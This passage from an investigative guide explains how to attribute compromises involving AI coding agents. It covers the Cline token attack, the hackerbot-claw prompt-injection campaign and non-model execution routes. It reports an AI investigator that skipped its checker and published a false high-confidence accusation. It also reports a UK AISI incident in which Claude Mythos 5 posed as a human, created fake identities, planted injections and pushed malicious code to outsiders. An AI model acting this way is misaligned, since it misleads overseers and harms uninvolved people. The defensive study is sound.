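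Cline had another chance to find the mistake when Khan forwarded the anonymous claim about working tokens. On 11 February, Cline replied that it had revoked all the old ones. It had also compared its releases since 21 December with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. That comparison could show whether anyone had already misused a token, but not whether a stolen one still worked, and the attacker used one that did on 17 February.

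Cline now publishes through OpenID Connect, which lets a workflow prove its identity to npm without a stored token. npm has also stopped tokens that skip two-factor authentication from adding maintainers or creating further tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Publishing a package isn't among the restricted actions, so a stolen token of this kind may still be enough for an attack like the one on Cline.

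### How an AI tool investigated the attack

Bargury did much of the investigation with Raptor, an AI security tool that runs on Claude Code and Bargury helped write. Raptor started from Cline's security advisory and ran several agents to search GH Archive, GitHub, the Wayback Machine and a copy of the repository. Other agents proposed an explanation, checked it against the evidence and wrote the report. Bargury published the session transcripts, so readers can see the mistakes as well as the findings.

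Bargury writes that Raptor identified the account, the issue and the malicious commits within five minutes. File times in the transcript suggest that finding the issue took longer. The session began at 10:57, and the first evidence file that included #8904 was saved at 11:27. Half an hour is still fast, and the issue's original title was an important find.

Raptor's first explanation wrongly blamed Khan for the attack. The checking agent rejected that explanation, partly because it cited six pieces of evidence that didn't exist and confused the person who reported the vulnerability with the person who exploited it. Raptor then produced a more cautious version with several possible explanations, but the checking agent rejected that too because it couldn't find the newly collected evidence in the file it was given.

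The coordinating agent merged the evidence files and wrote a third version, which again blamed Khan. It named the file "confirmed" and started the final report without sending this version to the checking agent. The report gave the accusation "HIGH" confidence. Raptor corrected it only after Khan said publicly that two of the accounts were Khan's test accounts but `glthub-actions` was not.

Bargury's questions exposed other errors. Bargury asked to see a blog post that Raptor had dated 1 January, and Raptor replied that there was no post, only a private report. Bargury then asked what evidence Raptor had that Cline had ignored Khan's reports, and it replied that its only source was Khan's post. Cline's post-mortem later supported Khan's account.

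mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) shows a similar correction to a callback address, a web address that records when someone's test code contacts it. Raptor's report had listed one as the attacker's. Bargury asked whether it came from Khan's post, and Raptor found that the evidence contained two such addresses. The listed one belonged to Khan's test. The other came from a comment that `glthub-actions` had posted in its own repository on 26 January. Without Bargury's question, security teams might have searched their logs for Khan's test address and missed the attacker's.

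The final report says the attacker's callback address came from commits in private forks, although the transcript shows it in a comment. The report also introduces the address while describing how secrets left Cline, but the comment was part of an unrelated test two days before #8904. Nothing published shows that Cline's secrets went to that address.

The report also contradicts itself about the deleted gist. The main text says Bargury could not recover it, while the list of indicators at the end says "RECOVERED via preserved commits". The surviving commit contains the gist's address and the command that downloaded the script, but not the script itself. "Recovered" may refer to that address and command. The script matters because it could show whether #8904 was meant to poison the cache or only to test whether Claude would run a command.

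### What a person has to check

Several of Raptor's other statements fail simple checks.

| Statement | What is wrong with it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3.0 appeared at 18:26 UTC | npm's raw timestamp, 1771327611398, converts to 11:26:51 UTC | Convert the raw value again |
| A fresh clone contains no deleted commits or signs of a force-push | A fresh clone normally leaves out both | Ask whether the search could have found them |
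| Khan had no activity in Cline's project | Khan's test account `gcbrun` had forked it | Search for the person's other accounts |
| The archive shows that `glthub-actions` opened #8904 | The saved record gives the account as "unknown" | Run the original query again |
| The attacker stole Cline's credentials at 22:51 Eastern time on 27 January | That is when the issue opened, about 22 hours before the next nightly job | Date each step separately |

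Raptor also misread an empty search result in the New Relic case. The day before opening #8904, `glthub-actions` had tried to run commands in a New Relic test project by hiding them in a branch name. Raptor concluded that the attempt had probably failed, partly because GH Archive had no record of a workflow run. But GitHub's public event feed doesn't include workflow runs, so the archive would have had no record even if a workflow had run. Bargury's final report called the attempt "a separate compromise" without showing that the commands had run.

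A person also has to compare the confidence ratings with the evidence. During the session, Raptor gave a "LOW" rating to the claim that `glthub-actions` published version 2.3.0, because it had no direct evidence. The final report rates the same claim "HIGH" but cites no npm record or other direct link. Before naming a person or an account, an investigator should open the record behind each link and ask what else could explain it. A second agent's approval isn't enough, particularly when the first agent can proceed without it.

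An AI investigator can also become a target. Raptor runs on a coding agent that can execute shell commands, and it read the full title of #8904, including the instruction to install the attacker's package. The transcript shows that it quoted the instruction but didn't follow it. Raptor also needs a credential for Google's database service to search GH Archive. Anyone using a tool like this should run it on an isolated machine, with a credential that only allows those searches.

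## When the suspicious file is the wrong answer

Raptor attributed the Cline attack to the wrong person, and an investigator can just as easily attribute a compromise to the wrong file. A hostile instruction in a project is such a striking find that investigators may stop looking too soon. The agent may have refused the instruction, or the file may have run code without any model reading it. The harmful command may also have come from outside the project, or there may have been no attacker's text at all.

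### Instructions that Claude read and refused

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of open-source projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but the profile doesn't prove what operated the account.

One target was `ambient-code/platform`, where a workflow started Claude Code to review pull requests. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw*, an article for StepSecurity, that pull request #732 replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, 109 lines of documentation, with instructions for the reviewing agent to add a comment to the README, commit and push the change, and post a review approving the pull request. The workflow downloaded the attacker's copy of the project and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md, so Claude received the attacker's text as the project's standing guidance. The attacker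 tried again in pull request #733 with instructions that resembled an ordinary review policy.

Claude refused both times and posted reviews warning the maintainers not to merge.

If the maintainers had later found an unexplained commit in this project, the workflow's log would not have been enough to blame the poisoned CLAUDE.md, even though the file would have looked like the obvious cause. The workflow had permission to write to the repository, and the log confirms that it fetched the attacker's copy. That shows only that the file was there for Claude to read. The log doesn't include Claude's reasoning, because the maintainers had turned off full output.

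The job summary, which GitHub displays separately from the log, settles the question because it preserved Claude's reasoning and every tool call. For #733, it shows 14 calls in 89 seconds and where Claude recognised that the CLAUDE.md in its context was the attacker's version. The list of calls is better evidence than the reasoning, since an agent can wrongly claim to have refused.

Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held during the campaign, but the workflow also protected the repository by limiting Claude to four commands, which could view pull requests, list issues and post comments. Claude couldn't have changed the README or pushed a commit even if the text had persuaded it. The false approval needed only a comment, so preventing it depended on Claude's refusal.

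The same account also attacked the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two issues that the account filed in the `datadog-agent` project on 27 February, about 14 minutes apart. A workflow used Claude to assign each new issue to a team. One issue contained instructions for Claude to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to edit the file that lists who must review changes. Both mentioned defences from the workflow's prompt, so the attacker evidently knew what it contained.

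Claude refused again, as the output of both jobs shows. But the attacker did get into a different Datadog repository that morning, `datadog-iac-scanner`. Its audit log showed that the attacker had pushed a new branch with a harmless commit.

The two hostile issues did not cause the unauthorised commit, though an investigator might well connect them because all three came from one account within two hours. The attacker pushed the commit at 05:46:45 UTC and did not open the first issue until about 07:28. To make the commit possible, the attacker had written a command into the name of a file in a pull request. A workflow inserted the names of changed files into a shell script, and the shell ran the command without any model taking part.

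An agent's refusal in one run doesn't show that it refused in others. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and for Haiku 4.5 it is 58.4% within only ten attempts. If an attacker filed a series of issues, the investigator therefore needs the record of every run those issues triggered.

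### How many of hackerbot-claw's attacks worked

Published counts of the campaign differ. Hamsen and colleagues used the account's activity log, which lists 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma names seven targets and reports "12+ pull requests", but the ones Sharma identifies by number also total 16. Both issues went to `datadog-agent`, an eighth repository, and the ninth presumably received only comments.

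The number of successes is less certain. Sharma's article gives it as at least four, five and at least six in different places, and InfoQ (2026) gives five of seven. The evidence for each target explains most of the difference.

| Target | Where the attacker put the text | What ran | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `awesome-go` | A script that checks quality | The attacker's code, which sent out an access token | Completed steps in the build log |
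| `akri` | A script that updates version numbers | The attacker's code | A completed step in the build log |
| `trivy` | A setup step | The attacker's code, which stole a token | The command in the build log, and a commit 19 minutes later |
| `datadog-iac-scanner` | A file name | The attacker's code | The commit in the audit log |
| `ai-discovery-agent` | A branch name | Probably the attacker's code | A pause of 2 minutes 38 seconds in a step that should be almost instant |
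| `RustPython` | A branch name | Part of the command | A decoding error in the build log |
| `platform` | CLAUDE.md | Nothing | Claude's job summary |

The best count is five, with four confirmed and one probable. Sharma rated the Datadog attack only "likely", but Datadog's audit log later confirmed it. Including RustPython makes six, although the shell there failed to decode the command and never downloaded the attacker's script. The figure of four may come from an earlier version of the article, which Sharma updated as more became known about Trivy.

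In all five successful attacks, a workflow ran the attacker's code or inserted the attacker's text into a shell command, and none depended on persuading a model. The Trivy attack did the most damage, because the stolen token let the attacker delete years of releases and led to the malicious editor extension. An investigator who finds a poisoned CLAUDE.md should therefore also check which workflows ran on the same pull request and whether they executed anything from it.

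### Files that run code without persuading a model

Some project files contain commands that a program runs automatically. If such a command caused the harm, the investigator could read the whole conversation between the developer and the agent and find nothing wrong.

Git keeps settings for each repository in a file, and some of them name a program for Git to run. For example, `core.fsmonitor` can name a program that reports which files have changed, and Git starts it when someone runs `git status`, which coding agents do frequently. Manifold Security drew attention to this route in September 2026. If an attacker has set `core.fsmonitor` to a malicious program, Git starts that program when an agent runs `git status`, but the session trace shows only the command and its normal output.

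Cloning a project doesn't copy this settings file, so the investigator must also find out how it reached the machine. It may have come in an archive of the complete project folder, or in a second repository hidden among the project's files. Opening the file as plain text, without using Git, is safest because even a Git command that lists the settings can start a program named in them.

**Session-start hooks.** A hook is a command in an agent's settings that the agent's program runs at a set moment. A session-start hook runs as soon as a session opens, without any decision by the model and possibly before the developer has typed anything. The Miasma campaign, which planted five files in Microsoft's `durabletask` project under a false date, used session-start hooks.

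In Claude Code, a session-start hook can both run code and deliver an instruction, because whatever it prints goes into the model's context. An investigator who finds one has to check each effect separately.

In 2026, AWS disclosed CVE-2026-12957, a flaw that involved Amazon Q automatically loading MCP settings from a project. The settings for a local MCP server include the command that starts it, so whoever wrote the file could choose a command to run on the developer's machine, even if the model never used any of the server's tools. The investigator should check the installed version of Q against AWS's bulletin before assuming it was vulnerable.

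In all three cases the deciding evidence is a process log, which lists the programs that ran on a machine, when each one started and which program started it. Security software on company laptops often keeps one, but somebody has to have turned it on before the incident. This invented extract shows what a session-start hook might look like:

```
09:14:02   editor           started by desktop
09:14:05   agent            started by editor
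09:14:06   sh helper.sh     started by agent
```

If the session trace shows that the model received its first request at 09:14:40, `helper.sh` had already been running for 34 seconds, so no text could have caused the model to start it.

The timing is less clear when the harm occurs in the middle of a session, so the investigator has to compare the process log with the tool calls in the trace.

| Explanation | Session trace | Process log |
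|---|---|---|
| The model followed an instruction | A tool call with the harmful command | The agent's shell started the command at that moment |
| A Git setting named a program | An ordinary Git command | Git started an unfamiliar program |
| A session-start hook ran | No matching tool call | The agent's program started the command as the session opened |
| MCP settings started a server | No matching tool call | The editor or agent started the command while loading the project |

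A replay test alone can't show whether the file caused harm by influencing the model or by running a command directly, because removing the file stops the harm in both cases. The investigator would identify the right file but misunderstand how it worked. A better check is to repeat the steps in an isolated copy without the model, by typing `git status` by hand or opening the project with the connection to the model blocked. If the unfamiliar program still starts, it didn't need the model.

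The right fix also depends on this difference. A team that blames an injection may switch to a model that resists hostile text better, but that won't stop a hook from running. It may also clean the rules file and leave the settings file in place, so the code runs again the next time someone opens the project.

### A payload stored outside the project

In the June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, the repository contained no harmful text. While setting up the project, Claude Code ran into what looked like an ordinary error. It followed the routine steps to fix the error, which led it to run a command that looked up a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and ran the record's contents. That gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

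The payload was in the DNS record, which its owner can change at any time without touching the project.

No instruction conflicted with the user's request, either. The user wanted the project set up, and each step looked like part of that work. A person who followed the same steps would have been compromised too. An investigator who looked for a sentence telling the agent to open a remote connection would not find one, and might wrongly blame an odd but innocent passage in the README.

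Most of the records that would reveal this attack are outside the session trace. The trace shows that the agent ran a setup command shortly after an error. The process log shows what that command started, and a setup script that looks up a DNS record and then opens a shell is worth investigating. A DNS log would show the lookup. Setup scripts routinely look up ordinary addresses to download packages, but they rarely need to request a text record and run its contents. A firewall or network log would show a connection to an unfamiliar server that began seconds after the lookup and may have stayed open for hours.

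Each of these sources has gaps. Many DNS logs keep the name a machine looked up but not the answer, which in this case is the payload. The lookup may also bypass the company's DNS server, leaving no entry in its log. The investigator should save a copy of the current DNS record immediately and note that it may no longer match what the agent received. If the process log keeps full command lines, it may contain the command from the original record.

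A later replay is also unreliable because the attacker controls the DNS record. If the attacker has since emptied the record, the setup steps will run without harm, and an investigator could wrongly clear the project. The isolated copy needs a substitute DNS server that returns the saved answer.

The hackerbot-claw attacks pose a milder version of the same problem. The text in the pull requests only downloaded a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker used a new address for the script in the RustPython attempt. Someone who has only the pull request can tell where the script came from but not what it did. A network log could settle whether the attack on `ai-discovery-agent` succeeded by showing whether the build machine contacted that server during the long pause.

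### An agent that attacked a project without a planted instruction

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, challenged several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project unrelated to the test.

The model had found a test machine that contacted GitHub and concluded that the machine might download malware from a repository there. It opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It then emailed the maintainers, posing as a human, and created a second identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers didn't accept the pull request.

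The pull request would have looked to those maintainers like the work of a human attacker, or of an agent that an attacker had taken over, but neither explanation fits. UK AISI writes in its *Incident Report* that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that it acted as it did to complete its task. No published account from the institute or Anthropic describes a planted instruction that led the agent to the project.

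The run did contain prompt injections, but Mythos 5 wrote them. It tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model also tried to steer AI code reviewers in five of the eight other runs Anthropic examined. A keyword search for hostile instructions would therefore find plenty in these sessions. The investigator has to check whether each one first appears in a tool result, which the model read, or in a tool call, which the model wrote.

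Some later runs are less clear. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. The messages were a carrier of sorts for those runs, although another agent wrote them rather than an outside attacker. Finding out how much they mattered would require replaying a later run without them.

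The repository that Mythos 5 attacked also contained a CLAUDE.md file, which an investigator would naturally suspect. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often cited the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent created for the exercise, not because of any instruction in it. They consider this inference invalid, because a human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. The model used the file as an excuse for the attack, so a trace that mentions it repeatedly could easily mislead someone looking for a poisoned file.

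### How the institute and Anthropic tested other causes

With no planted text to remove, investigators had to examine the task, the test environment and the model's own reasoning.

A mistake in the task instructions can't fully explain the unsanctioned behaviour. In ten runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of them. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

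The environment made the attack possible. The institute had allowed internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and given no specific instruction against targeting outsiders or deceiving people. These conditions don't explain why only ten of the 122 runs had unsanctioned actions. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

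Anthropic then replayed the session many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the session. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote the model's previous reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. A replay test for planted text makes the same kind of comparison, but here the suspect passage was the model's own reasoning.

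The timing of the edit mattered a great deal. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself 2% of the time, and an edit showing that it was dealing with real developers raised this to just 5%. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" keeps the model going once it has begun.

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI ran a similar test, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. The program had been replacing older parts of the session with summaries, so they edited the summary and let the model continue with simulated tool results. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, but Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. It usually stopped only when they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in three of 25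 runs.

These results match Anthropic's from the later starting points. They don't conflict with Anthropic's drop from 83% to 13%, because the institute made its edits after the model had already prepared the attack. The effect of the explicit prohibition also makes it more plausible that the lack of one in the original task contributed to the attack, though nobody has reported adding it at the start.

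Interviewing the model would have given the wrong impression of what it would do. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 would say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack when the researchers let it resume the task.

Why the model reasons this way is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge that their evidence about the role of training is indirect. UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, also leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

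The institute's work also shows that an agent can cause serious harm in a control run without the suspect text. In 100 simulated security challenges, which described earlier failed attempts and a permitted target, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The figures come only from security challenges, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this while fixing a test.

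Newer models may also behave differently in a replay because they recognise it as one. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of the simulated challenges, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the incident. They also can't tell whether the newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because they more often suspected a test. If the model doesn't misbehave in a replay, the investigator should check its recorded reasoning for signs that it suspected a test before ruling out the suspect text.

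### Separating these cases from a true injection

The investigator can work through five steps, beginning with the harmful action. If the record for a step is missing, the finding should list every explanation that remains possible.

1. Look in the session trace for a tool call that led to the harm. If a complete trace has none, the model did not carry out the planted instruction in that run, and the investigator should check any other runs that received it.
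2. Use the process log to find out what started the harmful program. If Git, a hook, an MCP setting or a workflow script started it, a file ran code without persuading the model.
3. If the model started it through an ordinary step in the user's task, follow the programs and network connections that came from that step. A harmful command that arrived over the network points to a payload outside the project.
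4. If the model's call was itself harmful, search everything the model had received up to that point for text that asked for the action. If a complete trace contains no such text, there may be no carrier, and the investigator should test the task's instructions and the model's earlier reasoning.
5. If the model did receive such text, run the replay test with and without it. A true injection is the best explanation if the harm is clearly more frequent with the text, and if the model, not another program, carries out the instruction.
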